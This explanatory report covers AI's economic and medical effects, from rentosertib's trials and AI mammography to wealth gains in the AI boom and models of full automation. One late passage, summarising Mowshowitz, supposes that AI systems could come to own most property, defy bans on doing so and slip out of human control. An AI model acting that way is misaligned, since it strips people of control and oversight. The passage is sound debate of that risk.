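DeepMind has kept tighter control of AlphaFold 3, which came out in May 2024, than of AlphaFold 2, whose code and database companies as well as universities may use. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins attach to other molecules, including drugs, so it is worth more to drug companies. At first DeepMind offered it only on a website, for non-commercial work and with a daily limit. After scientists protested, the company published the code in November 2024 and let academics apply for the trained model, still for non-commercial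 work only. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Hassabis also heads, can use the technology commercially.

The restriction didn't keep others out for long. In the same month, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a similar model that anyone may use, including companies. Such software is much easier to copy than a patented drug because a rival needs data, computers and skilled people, but not permission or clinical trials.

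### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease that gradually scars and stiffens the lungs, mostly in older people. Existing drugs slow it but don't reverse it, and the typical patient lives two to four years after diagnosis.

Insilico Medicine used one AI system to search for a protein to target with a drug and chose TNIK, which contributes to scarring. It used a second system to design a molecule that blocks TNIK. The company's scientists report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to having a molecule ready for formal safety tests. This work usually takes 2.5 to 4 years according to Insilico Medicine (2026), and 3 to 5 years according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review article.

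The drug then had to go through the usual trials in people, starting with a phase 1 safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers. Phase 2a looked for early signs of an effect in 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals and clinics, who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was how much air a patient could breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo.

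That result is promising but weak. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the averages are uncertain. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives likely ranges for the average of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres with the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 with the placebo, which overlap. The drug's range extends well above and below the roughly 80 millilitres that doctors usually consider the smallest change that matters to patients. The results on quality of life were inconclusive, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea.

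Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico Medicine took its drug rentosertib straight to phase 3 in China, skipping the larger phase 2b trial that often comes first. Insilico announced the first patient's dose on September 9, 2026, and calls the trial the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug made with generative AI. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients.

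The trial's lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. The company's own timetable, which Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, is at the slow end of that range:

| Step | Expected end | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 months |
| Treating the last patient and analysing the results | December 2029 | 13 months |
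| Preparing the application | March 2030 | 3 months |
| Review by the regulator | September 2030 | 6 months |

Insilico chose TNIK at the end of 2019, so the path from that choice to approval would take almost eleven years. AI saved between 1 and 3.5 years. Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, said that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". At least half of the people diagnosed with the disease in September 2026 will probably die before the approval date.

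Insilico owns the drug, and its shares trade on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Shareholders gain as soon as investors expect the drug to succeed, as in the example of the hypothetical drug factory. Patients gain only if the drug succeeds in its phase 3 trial and they, their insurers or their governments can pay the price the patent owner sets.

### The slowest stage

Before a drug reaches patients, its developers must choose a disease and a target, design a molecule, and test it in cells, animals and then people. They must then get it approved, manufacture it and find someone to pay for it. So far AI has clearly shortened the time it takes to choose a target and design a molecule, but there is much less evidence that it has shortened the other stages.

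Suppose a drug takes ten years from idea to approval: three for discovery, six for trials and one for the regulator's review. If AI cuts discovery from three years to one, discovery is three times as fast, but the drug arrives after eight years instead of ten, only 20% sooner. Even instant discovery would leave seven years. The general rule is

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − the stage's share of the total time).

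Discovery takes 30% of the time here, so making it infinitely fast would make the whole path only 1.43 times as fast. The *bottleneck* argument is that the slowest stages limit the speed of the whole. Amodei's forecast for biology requires a tenfold speed-up, so the trials would also have to be far shorter, or hundreds of them would have to run in parallel.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy and calls the slow parts "weak links". A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Work done mainly by thinking makes up about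 a third, and unlimited amounts of it would raise output by 50%, which matches the rule above.

In a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth speeds up slowly as machines take over more of the weak links. Output is 4% above its old trend after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Jones and Tonetti describe these numbers, from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), as preliminary. The numbers also depend on an assumed pace of automation, which critics dispute. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts that machines will take over the slow tasks much sooner and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

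Economic output is also a poor measure of medicine's value. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might add little to national income and still be worth more to most families than a large pay rise. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) makes this point in an otherwise cautious summary of Jones's work. Weak links delay such a cure without making it less valuable.

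### More candidates and better candidates

The time one drug takes is only part of the story, because AI can also change how many drugs succeed. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, forming an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They treat the productivity of science as a product:

productivity = α × β × γ × δ.

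Here α is the chance that a team finds a question worth asking, and β measures how well it turns existing knowledge into an idea. γ is the chance that a test of a design succeeds, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. Agrawal and colleagues think AI has helped most with γ, because design problems often have plenty of data and a clear measure of success. They think testing and regulation will probably be the bottleneck in medicine.

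In this formula, doubling any one factor doubles the result, however small the others are. This is consistent with the example of the ten-year drug, because the formula gives the number of successful drugs, while the example shows how long one drug takes. More than 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail. If AI found better candidates and raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each drug took as long as before.

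More drug candidates of the same quality would help much less, because hospitals, patients and trial staff are limited. Speakers at a Shanghai forum in September 2026 warned that the growing number of AI-designed molecules was straining laboratories and trials, and that faster early research doesn't guarantee a higher success rate, according to 金融界's *AI制药“快”与“慢”成行业焦点* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Insilico lists 31 molecules that it has taken to the point of formal safety testing. Regulators have cleared 13 of them for trials in people, and only rentosertib has reached phase 3.

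Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, which found that laboratories specialising in protein shapes hired more biologists after AlphaFold, because somebody had to check and interpret the predictions.

### Can AI shorten trials and approval?

Supporters of AI reply that today's slow stages needn't stay slow. Agrawal and colleagues list several ways AI could speed up testing, such as choosing suitable patients, analysing data and running laboratory robots. Amodei proposes reforms to drug approval with the same aim.

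Rentosertib's timetable gives an idea of how much time AI could save. Recruitment is the longest step, at 26 months for 320 patients at about 50 sites, or six or seven patients per site. AI that searched medical records for eligible patients might halve that. It could also draft the application and help the regulator check it. If recruitment took 13 months, the application one month and the review three, approval would come after 30 months instead of 48. The 13 months for the last patient's treatment and the analysis would barely change, because the trial measures patients' outcomes over a year. Only a different kind of evidence could shorten that, such as an early blood test that reliably predicts how the lungs will do, and regulators would need proof that it does.

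So far this is mostly potential. Proffitt calls the design of the rentosertib trial "surprisingly traditional", although Insilico sells its own AI tools for planning trials. The clearest time saving in the drug's trials came from skipping phase 2b, which a company and a regulator could have decided to do without AI. Skipping it also has a drawback, because phase 2b trials test whether a small early result is real before hundreds of people take the drug for a year.

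Shorter trials would change who gains as well as when. Suppose the company in the ten-year example applies for its 20-year patent when discovery ends.

| | Usual path | AI speeds up discovery | AI also speeds up trials and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery ends, patent application | Year 3 | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| Approval | Year 10 | Year 8 | Year 5 |
| Patent ends, copies allowed | Year 23 | Year 21 | Year 21 |
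| Years as the only seller | 13 | 13 | 16 |

Faster discovery brings both the drug and its cheap copies forward by two years. Faster trials bring the drug forward by another three years but the copies no sooner. Those three years benefit the company and patients who can afford its price, but not patients who have to wait for copies, unless the company licenses the drug early, as Gilead did with lenacapavir. Some countries extend patents to make up for long trials. Faster trials would shorten those extensions, so copies would arrive somewhat sooner there.

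### Reading mammograms in Sweden

AI can help sooner when it improves one step of an existing health service. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software scored each scan for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the scans with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published the full results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

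| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first row is the strongest result. Radiologists using AI caught more cancers without sending more healthy women for further tests, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The third row matters more for health, because cancers that appear between screenings are often aggressive, but it is less certain. With about 53,000 women in each group, there were roughly 82 of these cancers with AI and 93 without, a 12% gap that could be chance. The researchers set out to show that AI wasn't much worse than double reading, and they clearly succeeded.

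Nobody knows yet whether the women with AI-supported screening will live longer. Earlier detection makes treatment easier, but screening also finds some slow cancers that would never have caused harm, and treating those harms patients without benefit. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results from the same trial showed 29% more cancers found. Some of the additional cancers could be harmless ones, though the lower rate of cancers between screenings is some evidence that many were not.

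The software also cut the number of readings by 44%, from 2,000 per 1,000 scans with double reading to about 1,120. Radiologists can use the time saved for patients who need a biopsy or a consultation, and a programme with too few radiologists can screen more women. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, with higher pay, although Jones recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that year that hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is one part of the job, and the other parts became more valuable when reading got faster.

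The women in the trial got the better reading without having to choose it, buy it or know that it existed, because Sweden's public health service invites women for screening and pays for it. When the benefit comes through taxes and public services in this way, it reaches poor and rich women alike as soon as a programme adopts the software. The Swedish Cancer Society, the regional cancer centres and the government paid for the trial. ScreenPoint earns money by selling the software, and the health service saves money if the fee is lower than the value of the radiologists' time saved.

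This study was also slow. The first women joined in April 2021, and the full results took until January 2026 because the researchers had to wait two years after each woman's screening to see which cancers it had missed. By then, companies had improved this kind of software several times.

AI that reads mammograms better doesn't help women who are never offered one. Countries without a screening programme would first need X-ray machines, staff and treatment for the cancers found. Software can sometimes make up for more of what a country lacks. Google has helped build an AI model that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. The disease can cause blindness, but doctors can treat it if they catch it early. Manyika and Hassabis report 600,000 screenings so far, aimed at people who might otherwise get none, and expect at least 6 million more over the next decade through partners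 in India and Thailand. The patients the model identifies still need a clinic that can treat them.

### Which diseases get attention

AI doesn't decide which diseases to work on, and companies usually choose them by expected sales. Agrawal and colleagues mention the number of potential customers among the factors people will still weigh when they choose research questions in medicine.

Suppose a company must spend $300 million to discover a drug and $700 million to test it. A drug for a disease common in rich countries would earn $4 billion after production costs, and a drug for a disease common in poor countries would earn $500 million. The first drug would make a profit of $3 billion and the second would lose $500 million, so the company develops only the first. If AI cut the cost of discovery to $100 million, the first drug would become more profitable, but the second would still lose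 $300 million. Even if discovery were free, the second drug would lose $200 million. But if AI cut the cost of discovery to $100 million and also halved the cost of testing, the second drug would make $50 million. For neglected diseases, cheaper trials could therefore matter more than cheaper discovery.

Cheaper discovery would still make public money go further. Before AI, a government or charity would have had to add $500 million to make the second drug worth developing. With AI, it would need to add only $300 million, so $1.5 billion could support five such drugs instead of three. This gain depends on someone being willing to spend the money, as donors were for dwarf wheat and rice.

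Antibiotics have this problem even in rich countries. Researchers at McMaster University and MIT used AI to find abaucin, a molecule that kills *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that resists many drugs and infects hospital patients. Doctors save new antibiotics for the worst infections so that bacteria don't become resistant to them, which limits sales. AI made abaucin easier to find, but it doesn't give companies a reason to pay for the trials.

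Rentosertib falls somewhere in between. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is rare, but government incentives and the hope of a much bigger market have made it attractive to drug developers. The drug has "orphan" status in the United States, which gives companies tax credits and extra protection from competition for working on rare diseases. Zhavoronkov calls the disease a "gateway indication" because he hopes TNIK will turn out to be involved in more than 60 conditions and in ageing itself, and sales could be very large if he is right.

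The supply of data also pushes research toward the diseases that rich countries have paid to study, because scientists have measured the most about those diseases and AI works best where there is already a lot of data. Hao and colleagues analyzed 41 million papers and found, according to Agrawal and colleagues, that scientists using AI published three times as many papers as others, while AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive to begin with, so the first figure probably exaggerates the tools' effect. The evidence on narrowing is mixed, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who searched with AI drew on a wider range of earlier work.

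People with little-studied diseases may have to wait for AI to help them until somebody pays to collect the data, as African farmers waited for better cassava and sorghum. AlphaFold is a partial exception, because biologists had already measured proteins from all kinds of organisms, and its free predictions cover bacteria and parasites that no company had a commercial reason to study.

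## Who has gained wealth in the AI boom, 2022–2026

Insilico's shareholders can profit from rentosertib years before patients benefit from it. Since late 2022, shareholders in AI companies have made similar early gains on a much larger scale, because investors expect large profits and have bid up the shares. The richest 1% of American households hold about half of all the shares that households own directly or through mutual funds.

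### How wealth is divided

In the second quarter of 2026, US households held almost $186 trillion in wealth (what they own minus what they owe), according to the Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates. The richest 1% held 32.5% of it, the highest share since the series began in 1989, as Beren (2026) reports in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*.

Ownership of company shares is even more unequal. The richest 1% held 50.9% of shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half of households held 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026).

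| Group, mid-2026 | Part of all household wealth | Part of all shares and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | 15% | 25% |
| Rest of the richest 1% | 17.5% | 26% |
| Rest of the richer half | 65.2% | 48.5% |
| Poorer half | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The richest 0.1% of U.S. households number about 137,000 and are worth an average of $204 million, according to Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026). Their share of the country's wealth grew from 13.6% at the end of 2023 to 14% a year later, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), and reached 15% by mid-2026. The share held by the top 1% rose from 30.8% in the autumn of 2024 to 31.7% a year later in the St. Louis Fed's matching series, and then to 32.5%. Wealth inequality had been roughly level for several years before that, according to Bloomberg Government's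 *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), which attributes the recent rise mainly to three years of strong stock gains.

The poorer half held 3.5% of the country's wealth in 1989 and 4.1% in 1992, but less than 1% after the housing crash of the late 2000s. Ensign and Lahart (2026) report in *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* that this group's wealth has grown faster in percentage terms than any other group's since 2019, because house prices rose and the government sent households money during the pandemic.

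The wealth of the poorer half of households more than doubled, to an average of about $63,000 per household, a gain of more than $30,000. The average household in the top 0.1% gained about $106 million. Neither gain is adjusted for inflation. As in the invented country, both groups gained and the gap between them grew.

All these figures are estimates, and they are least reliable for the years of the AI boom. The Fed combines quarterly national totals with a detailed household survey it conducts every three years. The latest survey results are from 2022, so the Fed has to estimate who has gained since then. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the Fed assumes every group holds the same mix of shares. If the very rich hold more of their shares in AI companies than other groups do, the Fed has underestimated their gains.

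### Shares, houses and pension accounts

Rising share prices widen the wealth gap because the rich keep more of their wealth in shares. The top 1% hold nearly $33 trillion in shares, more than half of their net worth, while shares make up about 9% of the poorer half's net worth.

If share prices rose by 10% and nothing else changed, the top 1% of households would gain $3.3 trillion, or about $2.4 million each. The poorer half would gain about $39 billion, or $570 each. The top 1%'s share of all wealth would rise from 32.5% to 33.1%.

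The poorer half's main asset is the family home, usually with a mortgage. Zwick said high interest rates have slowed the housing market, and house prices have fallen relative to shares in some parts of the country. So part of the widening gap comes from homes, the middle's main asset, doing worse than shares, the main asset of the rich. The very rich also hold more in shares, relative to property, than the merely rich. The top 0.1% own $16.2 trillion in shares and nearly $2 trillion in property, while the rest of the top 1% own $16.7 trillion in shares and $4.7 trillion in property.

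Pension savers have gained more than these figures suggest. Many American workers and their employers pay into retirement accounts, such as 401(k)s, that usually hold mutual funds. The Fed counts this money separately. In early 2026 the top 0.1% of households held only 1.2% of it, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), and the rest of the top 1% held 10.6%, according to its series for that group. The other 99% therefore held about 88%, or roughly $14 trillion.

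People who have never bought shares themselves benefit from rising AI share prices mainly through retirement accounts. A worker with $50,000 saved, $35,000 of it in shares, gains $3,500 when share prices rise by 10%. But the worker usually can't spend the money until retirement, and a person with no account gains nothing.

Wider share ownership also means that more people lose money when prices fall. Shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

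### The SpaceX and Anthropic listings

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI, first sold shares to the public in June 2026. By July it was worth more than $2.1 trillion, according to CNN's *AI is powering an economy in which many Americans are falling behind* (2026). *About That Trump Economy* (2026) reports that the listing made Musk the first trillionaire. A trillion dollars is nearly a quarter of the combined wealth of the poorer half of American households.

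Anthropic followed in November with an even larger listing, selling 980 million shares at $83 each to raise about $81 billion. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the new investors bought about 5% of it, while founders, employees and earlier investors kept the rest. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. On paper, the new investors gained about $14 billion that day and the earlier owners about $240 billion.

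Most of the growth in these companies' value happened before the public could buy in. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They argue that much of a technology company's value lies in ideas that outsiders can't easily judge, and that publishing the details would help rivals. Large investors can afford to investigate such a company privately, so it raises money from them. The public sometimes gets a small indirect stake through listed companies, such as Microsoft, that own part of private ones, such as OpenAI.

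Their example of a company that ordinary savers couldn't invest in was xAI, Musk's AI company. SpaceX has since taken over xAI and gone public, so savers can now buy a stake in it, but at a price that already includes the early growth.

AI stocks fell sharply in the autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, closed about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The Fed's latest figures run only to the end of June, so they include neither this drop nor the Anthropic listing. If all stock prices fell by 10% from their June level and nothing else changed, nobody would be richer, but the top 1% would lose $3.3 trillion and their share of the country's wealth would drop to 31.8%, about where it was a year earlier.

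### Pay, prices and spending

Pay has also grown most slowly for the workers with the lowest incomes. CNN, citing the Atlanta Fed, reports that this was true of the bottom quarter of earners in the first half of 2026. Waya Media reports that in December 2025 pay was growing by 3% for high earners, 1.5% for middle earners and 1.1% for low earners.

Prices then rose faster. Official figures from June 2026 showed that higher energy prices had cancelled out eighteen months of pay rises for the average worker, according to *About That Trump Economy*. CNN attributes the price rises to war. AI data centres use a lot of electricity, but a war-driven jump in energy prices would have cut real wages even without the AI boom.

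AI may have hurt other businesses by taking up money and materials they would have used, which economists call *crowding out*. If AI companies borrow heavily, interest rates rise, and a furniture maker who could afford a new factory at 5% interest may cancel it at 7%. AI companies also compete with other firms for electricity, chips and construction workers. Maxime Darmet, an economist at the insurer Allianz Trade, told CNN that American business investment would be falling if AI were excluded, which is very rare outside a recession.

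Investment outside AI could also fall because of high energy prices and weak consumer confidence, which discourage a furniture maker from building a factory. To separate these causes from AI, economists would need to check whether investment fell most in industries that depend on borrowing or compete with data centres for workers and power.

A related claim is that the American economy now depends on spending by rich households. Waya Media reports that the top tenth make up nearly half of consumer spending, and CNN cites a figure from the research firm Moody's that they account for as much as 62% of economic growth. Mark Zandi, the firm's chief economist, warns in Fortune (2026) that the economy depends on share prices staying high, because the top fifth of earners own almost 90% of shares and mutual funds and spend more when these rise.

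The estimate that the top tenth of earners account for 49% of spending is probably too high. Sherwood News reports that the top 40% account for more than 60%. If the true number is 65%, the next three tenths account for only 16%, or about 5% each, while the poorer 60% account for 35%, or almost 6% per tenth. These higher earners would then be spending less per person than the poorer 60%, which can't be right. Either the top 40% account for much more than 65% or the top tenth account for much less than half.

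The direct effect of rising wealth on spending also looks modest. Sherwood cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that higher asset prices added 0.3 percentage points to the yearly growth of consumer spending in one quarter. If AI shares crashed, the rich would spend less and some people would lose their jobs, but this evidence falls well short of supporting the claim that the whole economy depends on the top tenth.

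### How much of the gap AI explains

Higher share prices can account for the 0.8-percentage-point rise in the top 1%'s wealth share between the autumn of 2025 and mid-2026. A rise of about 14% in share prices would have been enough to produce it if other assets had kept their value. The top 0.1%'s shareholdings grew by about 22% over the same months, from $13.3 trillion in the St. Louis Fed's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) to the $16.2 trillion that Osmonbekov reports. Some of that growth may come from data revisions or share purchases, but most of it probably comes from higher prices.

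Zwick says that high-performing technology companies drove a lot of the market's rise, so AI probably caused most of the recent increase in the wealth gap. But the increase is small compared with the gap itself. The top 1% already held nearly 31% of the country's wealth in 2024, and their share has been rising since the 1970s (CT Mirror, 2026). AI can't explain more than a couple of percentage points of their 32.5% share.

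The gap between the very rich and the rich also widened in earlier booms. The table compares the average wealth of households in the top 0.1% with that of households in the rest of the top 1%.

| Date | How many times richer the top 0.1% were |
|---|---|
| Early 1998, internet boom | 6.5 |
| Early 2003, after the crash | about 5 |
| Late 2007, before the financial crisis | 6.3 |
| End of 2019 | 6.2 |
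| Mid-2026 | 7.7 |

The gap shrank after the internet boom, and Zwick thinks today's gap may also come from passing events. He told Osmonbekov that it feels like "an artifact of the very specific economic shocks that are happening right now". Emmanuel Saez, one of the economists who estimated the income of the top 1%, also attributes the current rise mainly to the share market, according to CT Mirror.

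His colleague Thomas Piketty told the same reporters that "it's all due to policies", and that the very rich accumulate wealth easily when they pay little tax. The two explanations are compatible, because low taxes let fortunes build up over decades, while a boom can raise their value by a fifth in a few months. Tax policy better explains the size of the gap, and share prices better explain how it has changed since 2023.

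Trammell and Patel note that wealth has been more concentrated than income in every country and period on record, and that the United States is more unequal than other rich countries. This was already true before ChatGPT, so large fortunes can clearly arise without AI. But countries without AI companies of their own can miss the gains from the boom unless their savers own American shares.

### What happens when machines don't need workers

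Trammell and Patel worry less about today's share prices than about what would happen to inequality if AI and robots could do all work. They start from Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, in which he argued that inequality keeps growing unless wars, taxes or other shocks interrupt it, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. One of his examples is American universities. Between 1980 and 2010, those with larger endowments earned higher returns because they could hire better managers and invest in more kinds of assets.

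Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When machines need workers, each extra machine is less useful than the one before, as a third hammer is to someone with two hands. Building more machines therefore lowers the return on all of them and makes workers more valuable, which limits the growth of wealth at the top.

A small invented economy illustrates this. It has 100 workers, and output each year is

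output = 2 × machines × workers ÷ (machines + workers).

Competition pays each worker what one more worker would add to output, and pays owners what one more machine would add. Now suppose that robots become able to do everything a worker can do. The formula becomes

output = (machines + workers) ÷ 2.

| Machines | Total wages if machines need workers | Owners' income if machines need workers | Total wages if machines can replace workers | Owners' income if machines can replace workers |
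|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 89 | 44 | 50 | 100 |
| 400 | 128 | 32 | 50 | 200 |

If machines need workers, owners who build four times as many machines earn less than before, and wages more than double. If machines can replace workers entirely, wages stay at 50 however many machines there are, and the owners receive all the growth. With 10,000 machines, they would receive 99% of all income.

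There is strong evidence that machines have complemented workers. Owners of capital have received between 20 and 40% of income in rich countries for as long as there are good records. If machines could easily have replaced workers, that share should have risen as machines accumulated. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States. This is compatible with machines having harmed hand-loom weavers and American men without a high-school diploma, because a machine can take over one group's tasks and still make workers as a whole more valuable.

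If full automation ended income from work, income would be as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for listed shares. If all income came from wealth, and all wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

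Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, perhaps to 0.95, because some kinds of wealth would earn higher returns than others. Robots would make companies more productive, but they wouldn't make an ordinary house in Kansas City more productive. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022.

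Differences in saving would then widen the gap every year. Suppose one family has $1 million, earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it, while another has $100,000, earns 7% and has to spend half of that. After 30 years the first family has $17.4 million and the second has $281,000, so the first is 62 times as rich, up from 10 times. In the past, rising wages helped families like the second and falling returns slowed families like the first, but neither would happen with full automation.

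If robots did the work, poor countries would lose their best way of catching up, because a country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it already had. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because a worker with almost no equipment gains a lot from an imported machine. Oil and minerals would help a few countries, but all natural resources together earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

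### Would owners really end up with everything?

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), agrees that AI could raise the share of income that goes to owners. But he thinks Trammell and Patel don't show how that share would reach nearly 100%. Workers' share could instead fall from 60% to 30% and then stop.

He argues that owners will end up with nearly everything only if one of two things happens. Either machines become perfect replacements for people, leaving no task in which people have an advantage, or investors keep building machines forever, until owners' income far exceeds wages. Investors will do that only if the next machine, however many already exist, always earns enough to cover its depreciation (the value it loses each year) and the return savers demand for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5% a year.

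Depreciation could be very high for AI. A computer chip may work for years, but it loses value as soon as a better one comes out. Albrecht considers a loss of 30% a year plausible. If investors also need 3% a year for waiting, a machine that costs $100 has to earn $33 a year. Progress that makes machines better at replacing workers also makes last year's machines obsolete, so investing in new ones is less attractive.

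We can apply his argument to the invented economy by assuming that a machine costs one unit of output and has to earn 0.33 a year. The middle row of the table below uses a formula between the other two, output = ((√machines + √workers) ÷ 2)². Its elasticity of substitution is 2, ten times Allen's estimate for Britain in 1810.

| How well machines replace workers | Machines when building stops | Total wages | Owners' part of income |
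|---|---|---|---|
| Badly | 146 | 70 | 41% |
| Well, but not perfectly | 977 | 103 | 76% |
| Perfectly | It never stops | 50 | Approaches 100% |

Workers do best in the middle row, although they receive less than a quarter of all income. Their wages double from 50 to 103 while output more than quadruples. In the last row each machine always earns 0.5, so investors never have a reason to stop building them. But if machines lost half their value every year, they would have to earn 0.53 to be worth building, and nobody would build any even when they could do everything.

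Albrecht is right that an economy in which labour earns nothing is an extreme case, and that what happens on the way there matters. But even the outcome in the middle row would be an enormous change. A household with no shares would earn twice as much but own a much smaller part of the country's wealth, and households with shares could outbid it for land and influence. The rows also describe the average worker, and someone whose job the machines take first could lose a lot before average wages double. Albrecht also disagrees with Trammell and Patel about whether taxing capital would help workers, because investors might respond by building fewer machines.

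Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *Dos Capital*. He says the conclusion follows from the premises by basic mathematics, but the premises leave out the most important questions. Trammell and Patel assume that people will still own the capital, that they will control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and that everyone will respect property rights however large the fortunes become. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems may own property, the best investors among them will end up owning most of it, and he doubts that they would obey a ban forever. He thinks whether people stay in control at all matters more than which people own the machines.

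Mowshowitz is also less troubled by inequality itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. In the invented economy with 10,000 machines, a 2% tax on owners' income would raise 100, enough to triple what the workers have to live on. But he worries that great wealth turns into political power, and that people whose work nobody needs would have no way to insist on such a tax.

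Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about this. They note that workers who produce nothing might still have power because they could do damage. They add that a democracy could find ways to keep power widely shared, much as people took up exercise when they stopped doing physical work. Mowshowitz thinks machines would also take over the ability to do damage. His criticism is strongest for a world in which AI does everything. Until then, people still earn wages, vote and run the companies, and they can decide who owns the machines.

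## Who uses AI assistants and what they do to pay and jobs

Few households own enough shares to have gained much from the AI boom, but more than a billion people use AI assistants. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and write text and computer code. Cheap access to them is a benefit that supporters of AI promise and the public already has, but their effect on users' pay is much less certain.

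### Falling prices and free versions

The price of a given level of AI has fallen about 13-fold a year, a little faster than the tenfold Altman claimed, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes research by Epoch AI, an institute that measures progress in AI. Epoch worked out the cheapest way, at different dates, to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price fell by about 47% a quarter.

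In January 2025, an AI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model got the same score for 0.04 cents a question, less than 1/700 of the earlier cost.

The price of AI that reaches a given score falls fastest just after the first model reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until rivals catch up. Competition from generic makers also lowered the price of HIV drugs, but it took years to arrive, while rival AI companies seem to catch up within months.

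Answering a test question is much simpler than doing a job, where somebody usually has to check the work and have parts of it redone. The cost of checking and redoing work has probably fallen more slowly. Investors also cover the losses of some AI companies, so prices could rise or free versions could get worse if they stopped.

About eleven in twelve ChatGPT users have the free version for now. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million paying subscribers, including business accounts (Faisal 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). It reached this size in four years, much faster than home computers spread, partly because people could use it on phones they already owned.

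### What the assistants are worth to their users

A free product adds almost nothing to national income, so economists ask users how much money they would want to give it up. One question in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's online tracker, *What is generative AI worth?*, is whether people would go without all AI tools for a month for $10, $100 or $200. People who give up a paid version also save the subscription fee, so the payment they ask for measures their consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay.

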